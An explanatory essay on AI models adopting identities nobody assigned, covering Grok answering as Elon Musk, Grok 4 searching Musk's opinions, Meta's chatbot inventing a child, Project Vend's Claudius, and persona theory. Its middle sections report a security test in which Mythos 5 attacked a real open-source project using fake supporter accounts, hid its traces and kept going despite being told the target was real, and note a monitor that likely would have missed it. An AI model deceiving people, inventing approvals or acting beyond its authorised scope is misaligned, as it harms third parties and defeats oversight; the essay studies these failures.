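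If the instruction to draw on Musk's statements and copy his style was in effect on July 6, xAI had asked for something close to what it got, and the case mostly supports the view that developer steering explains the imitation. Grok would still have gone a little beyond the instruction by claiming to have lived Musk's life.

If the line was not live, it could not have caused the imitation, but an unpublished instruction from xAI or a choice the company made in training could have. The public record supports only the claim that the user did not ask for the imitation.

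### Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions

On July 9, three days after the Epstein answer, xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps and can run searches before it answers. Users can read a version of these steps, and within two days several had noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own.

The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behavior on his first attempt, on July 11 (Willison, 2025, *Grok*). He asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Early in its visible reasoning, Grok wrote that, as Grok, it had no personal opinions. It then searched the web for Musk's stance and X for Musk's posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas". The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

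Small changes in the question, and even a repeat of the same question, led to different searches.

| Question to Grok 4 | What it looked up | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Who do you support", asked by Willison | Musk's stance and Musk's posts | "Israel" |
| "Who do you support", asked by another user | Grok's own earlier statements | "Palestine" |
| "Who should one support", asked by Willison | General sources, in three web searches and two X searches | A long comparison of arguments |

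Willison had also seen two earlier examples of searches for Musk's views, from Jeremy Howard and Micah Erfan. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but none for a question about the best type of mango. People chose which examples to publish, so we can't tell from them how often Grok 4 did this. They show that several people could reproduce the searches, which nobody has managed with the Epstein answer.

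The search queries are also better evidence than an apology written afterwards. Grok's written reasoning might be wrong about why it reached an answer, but the list of results confirms that it searched Musk's account.

Willison checked whether the system prompt was responsible. Grok readily repeated the prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. For controversial questions, the prompt called for sources representing all sides. A third-party copy of the prompt, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025*, opens with "You are Grok 4 built by xAI" and also contains no instruction to consult Musk.

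Willison's best guess is that Grok has the information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so when a user asks for its opinion, its reasoning often turns to what Musk thinks. He suggested that Grok might have "a weird sense of identity" and thought there was a good chance that xAI had not intended the behavior.

Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, gave a slightly different account in The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. Ringer thinks people were demanding opinions from a model that can't have any, so it interpreted "Who do you support?" as a question it could look up, namely whom xAI's leadership supports. The two accounts are compatible. Ringer's explains why the model looks up anyone's views, including the run in which it searched for Grok's past statements, and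 Willison's explains why it so often picks Musk. The difference between "who do you" and "who should one" supports both accounts, because only the first is a question about the model itself.

Tim Kellogg, an AI architect at the software company Icertis, told the same outlet that past oddities had come from changes to the system prompt but that this one seemed "baked into the core of Grok". Two days later xAI more or less agreed. In a comment in an updated version of the prompt, which The Decoder published on July 13, a developer conceded that forming preferences from the developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The plan to fix the model suggests that the cause was not a line in the prompt, which xAI could have deleted.

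xAI's statement of July 15 described the same route from "What do you think?" to Musk's opinions that Willison had guessed at. The company added a line to the prompt requiring Grok's answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A separate change, which Willison also recorded, dealt with questions about Grok itself. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 had searched the web and found a meme about an earlier Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The new instruction told it to distrust outside sources on such questions and to "represent the identity you already know".

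These changes tell the model to resist a tendency but do not remove it. In its July 15 statement, xAI mentioned only changes to the prompts, so the statement does not establish whether the company ever made the promised fix to the model. xAI also did not explain which part of training had produced the tendency. It had released Grok 4 without a system card, the kind of report on testing and known risks that OpenAI published for GPT-4o. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called the missing safety reporting "reckless" and cited the searches as a concerning behavior that xAI had not documented.

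### Adopting someone's views and speaking as them

Grok 4's searches for Musk's views are not unprompted imitation as defined here, although they are often described alongside the Epstein answer as more of the same behavior. Grok 4 adopted Musk's opinion without claiming to be him. In Willison's test, it used "I" to mean Grok throughout, and its visible reasoning referred to Musk as someone else, whose stance "could provide context, given his influence". Even someone who read only its one-word answer, "Israel", would have known that a chatbot had written it.

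In the Epstein answer, by contrast, Grok spoke as Musk. It had no view of his to adopt, because the user had asked about facts rather than for an opinion. A reader who missed the account name could have mistaken the reply for Musk's own statement about a sex offender, which is a much more serious misunderstanding than being wrong about where a chatbot's opinion came from.

xAI's repairs fit the searches better than the Epstein answer. The line about independent analysis concerns beliefs. The line about Grok's identity applies when a user asks about Grok, and @dodgemyspells had asked about Musk. Read literally, neither would have prevented "I visited".

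One fault could still lead to the other, because a model that treats Musk's opinions as the ones it ought to give may need less prompting to write as Musk in the first person. But Grok 4 ran the searches, while the Epstein answer came from the bot that ran on Grok 3, and no one has published a case in which Grok 4 moved from looking up Musk's view to speaking as Musk. The Epstein answer appears to be the only recorded case of any Grok model speaking as Musk.

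### Five possible causes of the Epstein answer

Each explanation that people have offered, or could reasonably offer, would leave evidence in records that xAI or X should hold. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

| Possible cause | Record that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Grok copied Musk's own words and kept the pronoun | The posts and pages that Grok retrieved for this reply, including a first-person statement by Musk with the same details |
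| A prompt told Grok to write as Musk | The full prompt behind this reply, and reruns in which the first person disappears once the instruction is gone |
| xAI trained Grok heavily on Musk's posts | The training data, and a comparison with the version of Grok from before that training |
| Grok inferred from its identity that it should speak for Musk | Reruns that name a different owner, in which "I" comes to mean the new owner |
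| A person wrote or edited the reply | The account's posting log, showing a manual entry or a stored answer |

Copying is the explanation that requires the fewest new assumptions. Willison noted in February 2025 that Grok 3 apparently searched for relevant X posts as part of every response. Musk posts on X in the first person, so a question about him could easily bring up his own words, which Grok then had to condense into a short reply. Copying would explain the change at the colon, where Grok's introduction would end and the borrowed text begin. Walls also reported that xAI had just removed the instructions to be careful with X posts. If so, such an error would have become more likely that weekend.

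However, copying one statement can't fully explain the reply, which covers the visit, a 2023 subpoena in a lawsuit involving the bank JPMorgan, and the photobomb. These probably come from more than one source. But once Grok had produced "I visited", it was most likely to continue in the first person, even where the source had "Musk", just as a voice model's slip would tend to last for a phrase or a sentence.

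Moulton was speculating that Grok's prompt instructed it to answer as Musk, but an earlier version of the prompt did contain an instruction about him. In February 2025, users found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without Musk's involvement and that the company had reversed the change.

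Grok rarely spoke as Musk, which is a problem for the explanation that an instruction in its prompt caused it. A prompt affects every conversation that uses it. After the unauthorized prompt change in May, for example, Grok brought up South Africa in answers about baseball, animals and taxes. A general instruction to answer as Musk should likewise have produced first-person replies on many subjects. An instruction that applied only to questions about Musk could still explain why such replies were rare, and so might a mild instruction to emulate his style, if the model overdid it only occasionally.

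Finding a prompt instruction would not rule out a problem with the model either. Willison quotes a comment by Ian Bicking, who objected to blaming the Hitler posts on a prompt update alone because he thought a small change to the prompt could not push other companies' models that far. A similar question here would be whether another company's model, given the same line about style, would also have claimed Musk's past as its own.

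The evidence that training caused this behavior is weaker. Czopek reports that xAI trained Grok partly on X posts, which presumably include many of Musk's along with those of millions of other people. In June 2025 Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to train Grok on, and Walls thought Musk's posts suggested that xAI was also adjusting the model itself in early July. None of this is evidence that xAI gave Musk's own posts special weight. If it had, Grok would probably also answer as Musk on other subjects he posts about, such as cars and rockets.

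Inference from identity is the best-supported explanation of Grok 4's searches, but it fits the Epstein answer poorly. The searches followed questions addressed to "you", which the model apparently took as questions about xAI or its owner. In the Epstein question, the user named Musk in the third person and asked for evidence, so there was no "you" for Grok to reinterpret. Grok might still have associated itself with Musk closely enough to confuse the two. Researchers could test this directly by changing the owner named in the prompt. Similar experiments have changed what other models are told about themselves, but xAI has not published one on Grok.

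Sauertieg wrote that Musk seemed either to have typed the answer himself or to have had it coded in for questions about Epstein. He cited the pronouns, the sensitive subject and his belief that Grok had never done this before when asked about Musk. A manual post was possible, since Mowshowitz says there are "notably rare exceptions" to the model writing @grok's posts. But Musk could have used his own account, and anyone secretly writing as Grok would have had good reason to avoid "I". It is a little more plausible that an employee put together a stored answer from Musk's statements. If a person did write the reply, the case is not evidence about AI imitation.

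Copying fits the wording and the rarity best, and it would make the answer look much like an ordinary malfunction. That is a judgment of plausibility, made without the logs. The share of questions about Musk that Grok answered in the first person would be a better measure of rarity than the share of all its posts, most of which had nothing to do with him, but no one has published that figure. Tenbarge put Grok's total output at about 15.5 million posts since November 2023. One known slip in that many posts would be a tiny rate, and if readers had missed 99 slips for every one they noticed, the rate would still be only one in 155,000.

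xAI could measure it. To find the cause of the Hitler posts, the company ran ablations, which means that it removed instructions from the prompt and checked whether the behavior went away. It also simulated the threads that had set the posts off. The same method would work on the Epstein question: rerun it many times with the original prompt and search results, count the first-person answers, then take out Musk's posts or the suspect instructions and count again.

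## Models that pose as invented people or write the user's words

Grok's answer about Epstein may be the only one of its kind, and OpenAI published only one recording of GPT-4o's fault. Neither case is enough on its own to establish whether AI models tend to take on identities that nobody gave them. Other models have done so, but usually with invented identities. Those cases fall outside the definition of unprompted imitation, but they are useful for comparison, and one is much better documented than Grok's.

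### A parent and a shopkeeper

In April 2024 a parent in a New York City Facebook group asked parents of children who were both gifted and disabled about the city's programs for gifted pupils. Meta's AI chatbot replied that it had such a child at a particular public school in the city. According to 404 Media's *Facebook’s AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child*, the group had tens of thousands of members, and the chatbot eventually apologized and said it had no "personal experiences or children". Discover Magazine describes a similar answer in a group near Boston for swapping unwanted things. The chatbot offered one member a camera and an air conditioner "that I never ended up using", neither of which existed.

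The chatbot made the parent up, so it was not imitating a real person. Nobody asked it to play a parent, but the question was close to a request for that because it invited replies from people with experience, and in a parents' group most useful replies to such a question start with the writer's own child. The invented child only filled out the answer, but the error mattered to readers because it made the advice sound more trustworthy.

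A longer episode occurred in Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and the company Andon Labs. They put Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and named the model Claudius. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes part of the system prompt, which included the line "You are the owner of a vending machine" and an instruction to make a profit.

The Decoder reports that on March 31 Claudius made up a deal with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out the mistake, Claudius threatened to switch suppliers. It then claimed to have signed contracts in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie". Anthropic replied that a language model couldn't do that. According to Anthropic,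 quoted in PC Gamer, Claudius became "alarmed by the identity confusion" and tried to send many emails to the company's security team. It then made up a meeting with that team, in which someone supposedly told Claudius that it believed it was a person because of an April Fools' joke. After that it went back to running the shop.

Claudius never claimed to be any particular person, although it did invent statements by the staff of two real companies. The system prompt partly explains why it posed as a human, since the owner of a vending machine is normally a person who can sign contracts and carry things. But the same prompt presumably applied before March 31, so it doesn't explain the timing. The imagined deal with Sarah came first and may have made the later claims more likely, because someone who does business with Sarah could plausibly have met her.

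Claudius's false identity worked against its goal of making money. Claudius promised deliveries it could not make and quarreled with the company that handled its restocking. It also emailed security, which shows that a confused model can act on its confusion. A model in the same state with the power to cancel contracts could have done real damage.

Anthropic later described the episode as a "strange identity crisis". According to Vending Times, the company took it as a sign of how unpredictable models can be when they work from a very long record of earlier events, but did not conclude from one case that such crises would become widespread.

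### Fake identities in a security test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded a case in which false identities did serve a goal. AISI was measuring how well AI agents could break into computer networks. Each agent had to work alone, over many steps, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organizations on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic makes available only to selected organizations, took 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%.

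In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, where anyone can propose changes but maintainers decide which to accept. The model researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press for approval. According to SC Media, a second account defended the first, posing as a user of the software who had independently reviewed the change. A developer who thought the code was malicious told Reuters that the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion until he tested the code in isolation. The project rejected the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

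AISI calls the identities fake and does not indicate that any of them belonged to a real person. The Record likewise calls them "fake online personas", and Semafor calls them sockpuppets, which are false accounts that someone runs to make their own view look popular. The model had researched the real maintainers, so it had some material for posing as one of them, but AISI describes only invented supporters.

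Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the deception to the model's pursuit of its task. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of uninstructed, sustained and potentially deceptive behavior against a real person.

The fake identities were useful for the task because a change looks safer when an apparently independent user has vouched for it. When people challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduces working notes from the run, in which the model lists an account among its resources and records which earlier accounts had failed. Unlike Claudius, which wrote as if it really were a man in a blazer, Mythos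 5 kept its invented people separate from itself and treated them as replaceable.

It was wrong about other people's identities, though, and called the real developers it was targeting "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise.

### What happened when researchers replayed the attack

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on October 23, 2026. AISI (2026) describes *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* as an attempt to learn how alignment failures contributed to the incident, alongside weaknesses in the test's security.

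During a long task, a model periodically summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas". They then inserted as many as 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the test. They either let the model continue from each version in a simulation without internet access or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

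With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications that the target was real and outside the authorized scope, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section ordering it not to attack, which stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs. They find the other three concerning. The sample is small, so the true rate of attacks despite the order could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

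Anthropic's replays gave similar results. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% figure isn't directly comparable with AISI's, because AISI measured whether the model continued an attack already under way and counted preparation as continuing.

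Like Mythos 5, other models acted in ways that did not match their answers. In AISI's replays, six of seven models often attacked in circumstances where they answered that an attack would harm real people. This finding depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated. They identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument across the models, all of which favored that conclusion. For example, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on, although an AI classifier judged that the new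 evidence made this less likely in 18 of 25 runs. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that leans toward whatever conclusion lets the task continue.

The replays measured attacks, not how often a model would invent people to support one. AISI also ran a larger set of simulated tests with 100 scenarios, and recorded creating a fake identity as one stage. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, reached that stage in 54 of 200 runs. But *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) also applies that label to opening an account on the code-hosting site GitHub, so the figure is not a rate of impersonation.

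The larger tests give some evidence about motive. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and when it stopped short, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver the code, and its reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. Some of that improvement may not be real, because newer Anthropic models also recognized much more often that they were in an alignment test.

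### How much the test conditions explain

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It had not instructed them to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people. The system prompt gave the model the role of a cybersecurity expert in a competition and told it not to give up if its first approach failed. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the rules.

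These conditions support a milder interpretation. In Semafor's account of it, the agents were taking a test of offensive hacking and doing what it required. Semafor also gives the objection that Anthropic, in the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave, tells it to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behavior, but points out that in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

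Anthropic's first response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), stressed the need to discuss how to evaluate capable agents safely. In October the company said that its own systems would have flagged the behavior immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. It added that the underlying failures were "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents like these". However, Järviniemi and colleagues write that in a separate incident during Anthropic's own testing, the company's offline monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

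The permissive conditions explain how an agent could reach real people better than they explain why it invented supporters, because turning off a filter doesn't give a model the idea of inventing them. A model that believed everyone in the exercise was simulated might treat lying to them as part of the game, and AISI could not establish what Mythos 5 believed during the original run. But the replays weaken that explanation, because the model kept attacking even when it could correctly answer that a real person would suffer.

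### Writing the user's side of a conversation

Something similar to the voice slip can happen in text, when a model writes the user's next message. Chat software typically stores a conversation as one running text, with markers that show whose turn it is. A model could continue that text past its own reply, as it could continue a play with the next character's line. Post-training teaches it to end its reply with a marker, and the software then waits for the user. If the model leaves out the marker, it may go on to write a question or an approval that didn't come from the user.

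Writing the user's words would count as unprompted imitation, because the user is a real person. In an ordinary chat it would usually do little harm, since users know what they have and haven't written. The danger is greater with an agent that works for hours while nobody reads its output. An invented "yes, go ahead" from the user could stay in the agent's record, and the agent might later treat it as permission.

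AISI documented a related behavior in its simulated tests, where attacking models sometimes reasoned that a generic message from the user to continue the task authorized the attack. The models had not written the message, but they read into it an approval it did not contain. Mythos 5 also occasionally cited its own posts to the software project as evidence that the test's designers controlled the maintainer, which comes closer to mistaking its own words for someone else's.

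The summaries that agents write for themselves can also lead to this kind of error. Mythos 5's original summary described real people as "personas", and the model continued from that summary. However, Järviniemi and colleagues removed the word from all their replays and the attacks continued, so the model did not need the misleading label to continue them.

Claudius went further and made up statements by other people. One was an explanation from the security team, which worked like an approval because it gave Claudius a reason to drop the question of its identity and return to selling snacks.

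None of these cases involves a model writing its user's next turn, so they are only indirect evidence for that fault. The causes may also differ. Claudius gained nothing from imagining Sarah, whereas a model that treats "continue" as permission can carry on with its plan. A laboratory could test whether this benefit matters by letting a model run past the end of its reply many times and counting the approvals it writes for the user. If the model wrote approvals more often when it needed one to finish its task, confusion about whose turn it was would not fully explain them.

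### Slips and purposeful impersonation

A model slips into another identity when something in the context makes that identity a likely continuation, whether or not it helps with anything. In purposeful impersonation, the model adopts an identity for its effect on someone else.

| Case | Real person imitated? | What seems to have led to the identity | Did it serve a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's assistant | No | A question addressed to parents | No, beyond completing an answer |
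| Claudius | No | Its role as an owner, then its own invented dealings | No, it hurt the business |
| Mythos 5 | No known case | A maintainer who had to approve the code | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Yes, the user | The user's voice in the input, perhaps after an incomplete turn | No sign of one |
| Grok | Yes, Musk | Unknown, perhaps Musk's own posts or an instruction | No sign of one |

The GPT-4o case looks like a mistake. Imitating the tester's voice did not help the model answer the tester. OpenAI found that such imitation correlated with coughs and inaudible messages, which suggests that confusing input triggered it, rather than any advantage to the model.

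Grok's answer is harder to classify without xAI's logs, but on the available evidence it also looks more like a slip. The reply appeared under Grok's own name, so it was a poor way to pass as Musk. Its denials of wrongdoing would have suited Musk, which might suggest a purpose, but if an instruction from xAI caused the reply, the purpose was the company's and not necessarily the model's.

The line between error and deception is not always sharp. Mythos 5's claim that real people were simulated may have been a sincere error, in the sense that its reasoning treated the claim as true, but it was also convenient. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favored models that reach false conclusions when those conclusions help them finish tasks, though they have little direct evidence for this. Training could in principle favor a model's errors about itself in the same way. For example,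 an agent that mistook itself for someone with the authority to approve a change would remove an obstacle to its task without planning to deceive anyone.

The distinction also affects which safeguards work. OpenAI's classifier can catch a slip because the voice doesn't match the one the model is supposed to use. An invented reviewer creates no such mismatch, so monitoring how the agent uses its accounts may be the only way to detect one. A model that deliberately posed as a real person would present both problems, but none of these models did so. GPT-4o and Grok imitated real people for no apparent purpose, while Mythos 5 had a purpose but used people it had made up.

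## Why a model trained on human text and speech would imitate people

Anyone who treats unprompted imitation as evidence of an alignment problem has to explain why a model would imitate a real person for no apparent purpose. The usual explanation comes from a theory about text models, which holds that a newly pretrained model has no voice of its own and sounds like someone because it is predicting what that person would say next.

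### From simulators to personas

A 2022 online essay set out the theory, describing language models as simulators. A simulator in this sense works like the laws of physics, which determine what happens next but have no goals. The characters in the model's text, called simulacra, can have goals, just as people in a physical world can. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) developed the idea into an account of chatbots as role-players.

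Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to an improviser because they think it doesn't settle on a character in advance. Many characters would fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, but a chatbot picks nothing and only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers.

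Their account also covers how a model uses the word "I". Most of the speakers who say "I" in the training text are human, so a model will tend to use the word as humans do unless further training teaches it otherwise. That would explain why Claudius described its blazer and tie. In a milder example from Marks and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when someone asked it why humans crave sugar.

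However, Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, which have had only pretraining. They warn that further training might break down the distinction between the simulator and its characters. GPT-4o and Grok had both gone through post-training, so the role-play account may not apply to them without modification.

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, extends the theory to finished assistants. In this account, pretraining leaves a language model with many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, for example that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then acts as evidence, adding weight to the hypotheses that predicted the trained reply and reducing the weight of the others. A range of possible Assistants remains after training, so chance and the content of the conversation affect which one the user meets.

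This theory is mainly about versions of the Assistant. A model that speaks as its user or its owner is no longer playing the Assistant at all. Marks and colleagues say this can happen too, but discuss it only briefly, in an appendix on breaking character, so applying their theory to GPT-4o and Grok means extending it.

### The argument in four steps

1. *Pretraining rewards a model for predicting whoever is speaking.* A correct guess about a senator's next word counts for as much as a correct guess about a teenager's.
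2. *The model therefore learns to represent many speakers.* A speaker's values and habits persist from one sentence to the next, so inferring them makes the rest of the text easier to predict, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* explains.
3. *Post-training makes one assistant persona likely but does not erase the others.* Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, conclude from measurements of three open models that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant persona.
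4. *An unusual or ambiguous context can make another speaker more likely.* Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 a message consisting only of the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which programmers use as a placeholder. The model replied with many lines of computer code, apparently because it took the conversation for part of a program.

The first step describes the training, and the second is a natural inference from it. Most of the disagreement is about the third. The fourth depends on the third, because no context can bring back a speaker that training has removed. The code example also shows that "speaker" is too narrow a term, because the model continued a plausible document in which nobody in particular was talking.

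### How noise can change the speaker

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the idea as a weighted mixture over speakers. With a list of separate speakers in place of their continuous range, it becomes

p(u | c) = Σ_z p(z | c) · p(u | z, c),

where c is the context, u is what comes next and z is the speaker. The earlier formula for voices has the same form, but here z also includes the speaker's beliefs, goals and mood. By Bayes' rule, the weight of each speaker, p(z | c), is proportional to p(z) · p(c | z), which is the speaker's starting weight multiplied by how well that speaker would fit the context.

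Suppose there are only two possible speakers, the assistant and the user. After post-training, the model gives the user an invented weight of 1% before taking into account the last thing it heard.

| Last thing heard | Probability if the assistant speaks next | Probability if the user speaks next | Resulting weight of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete question and a pause | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.01% |
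| Half a sentence and a cough | 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.8% |
| A passing siren | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1% |

After a cough, the user's weight is (0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.048. That is about 1 in 21, compared with about 1 in 10,000 after a complete question, though the network is the same in both cases.

The shift depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival is true. For the cough, the ratio is 5 in favor of the user. The siren is also unusual, but it is equally unusual whoever speaks next, so its ratio is 1 and it doesn't change the weights. The theory therefore predicts slips after noise that is evidence of a different speaker, not after all noise.

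The same arithmetic shows why a slip would tend to last. If a word in the user's voice is 1,000 times more probable from the user than from the assistant, one such word raises the user's weight from 4.8% to 98%. Text could have the same effect as the cough. If Grok's search returned several first-person posts by Musk, they could have made Musk a more likely speaker.

In a similar formula, *R²A* (2026) separates persona selection (the choice of z) from persona realization (how the model then behaves as z). A model sounds like somebody else when it selects the wrong speaker and realizes it well. PersonaPlex's speech after ten minutes is better described as poor realization, where the model selects the right speaker but sounds like a damaged version of itself. Marks and colleagues attribute many odd mistakes to poor realization, such as a model's claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They compare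 these mistakes to an author getting a fact wrong while writing a knowledgeable character.

### Where a model's aims would lie

The four steps are enough to support the weak form of the alignment reading, but the strong form is also about aims, so it depends on which part of the system, if any, has them.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", because the simulator has no goals and its characters only play at having them. They don't find this very reassuring, though, because a chatbot that can send email or use a bank account can do real damage while playing a part.

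Marks and colleagues treat the question as open and describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the persona and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is a "masked shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. The router view lies in between. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch personas whenever a user seemed bored, even if none of the personas cared about engagement.

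The right-hand column of the table is an inference from each view.

| View | Where the aims lie | What a slip into another person's voice would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Nowhere, strictly speaking | A different part, along with the behavior that belongs to it |
| Operating system | In the persona | New aims along with the new speaker |
| Router | In the personas, plus a simple drive in the mechanism that chooses between them | Possibly a choice that serves whatever the training rewarded |
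| Masked shoggoth | In the network | Little, because the aims behind the mask are unchanged |

The strong form is most persuasive on the operating-system view, because if all the aims belong to the persona, replacing the persona replaces the aims. But the new aims would be those of the person imitated, and a model with a product tester's aims wouldn't be obviously dangerous. The concern must be that if a cough can lead the model to imitate a tester, some other context could lead it to imitate someone with worse aims.

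On the shoggoth view, an accidental slip is poor evidence of hidden aims. It may even be evidence against them, because an agent deliberately playing the Assistant would have reason to play it well.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider which entity would have a model's beliefs and desires, if anything does. Their three leading candidates are the virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in a single conversation, a persona within one conversation, and a persona across all of a model's conversations. If it is the virtual instance, the same subject could speak first as the assistant and then as the user, and might keep its aims throughout. A slip could instead bring in a different subject if beliefs and desires belong to a persona. Beckmann and Butlin think that none of the three can be easily dismissed, so the strong form needs an argument that a change of speaker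 is a change of aims.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that a model's preferences can affect what it writes in a user's voice. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. The model would have to work out a probability with dice if the coin landed heads, a task it tends to prefer, or write a program to help poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. When the model completed the user's sentence, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In 50 variants of the test, the model before post-training mostly gave the two outcomes about the same probability.

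So the model wrote as the user but followed the Assistant's preference. Marks and colleagues say that several views can explain this. The network may have absorbed the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes. Either way, a model could start writing as the user and keep its own preferences. A change of voice would then be weaker evidence of a change of aims. But it would be more worrying if the model invented the user's approval, because it would tend to invent approvals it preferred.

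### Prediction errors by another name?

A skeptic can object that the mixture formula explains nothing, because the rules of probability let anyone write a prediction as a weighted sum over a hidden variable, even one the model doesn't represent. GPT-4o predicted the wrong sounds, and calling this a change of speaker may only redescribe the error.

The evidence for personas can be criticized in a similar way. Marks and colleagues rely partly on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code starts to express harmful intentions on unrelated subjects. They explain this by arguing that writing such code suggests a malicious character. One commenter on the essay replied that most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better, so the theory could have explained the result just as easily if the model had stayed friendly.

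One of the essay's authors replied that the training examples were too blatant to look like honest mistakes. The author also cited a model trained to use archaic bird names, which began answering other questions as if it lived in the 19th century. The opposite result could hardly have counted in the theory's favor. The commenter still thought the insecure code was ambiguous but conceded that the bird case was harder to explain away. The commenter reasonably prefers predictions made in advance, and that preference also applies to unprompted imitation, since the theory's supporters are explaining the GPT-4o and Grok cases after the fact.

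The idea of a persona is useful if it helps predict which behaviors change together. *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes personas as bundles of traits that are correlated in the pretraining data. A model that starts to talk like a particular person should therefore also become more likely to show that person's opinions and habits. There would be no reason to expect this if the model had only chosen the wrong sound or pronoun.

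### How much of the imitator survives training

The other main objection is that post-training removes most of the model's tendency to imitate. Kang and colleagues use the mixture to describe pretrained models but argue that it no longer fits assistants well. Post-training aims for a single consistent voice, so the personality part of z becomes largely independent of the context. In the worked example, the cough would then barely change the weights.

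One study compared seven open models before and after they were trained as assistants, using several sets of conversations. Human replies were about as predictable to the pretrained models as the models' own replies. The assistants' own replies were very predictable to them, but human replies were much less so. An assistant that wrote its user's next message might therefore still sound like an assistant.

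Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, could take this further. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, studied a version that gives the reward when an automatic check finds the final answer correct. In a simplified model of this training, each style of answering changes weight according to

new weight ∝ old weight × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)μ],

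where μ is the chance that the style leads to a correct answer, and β measures how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behavior.

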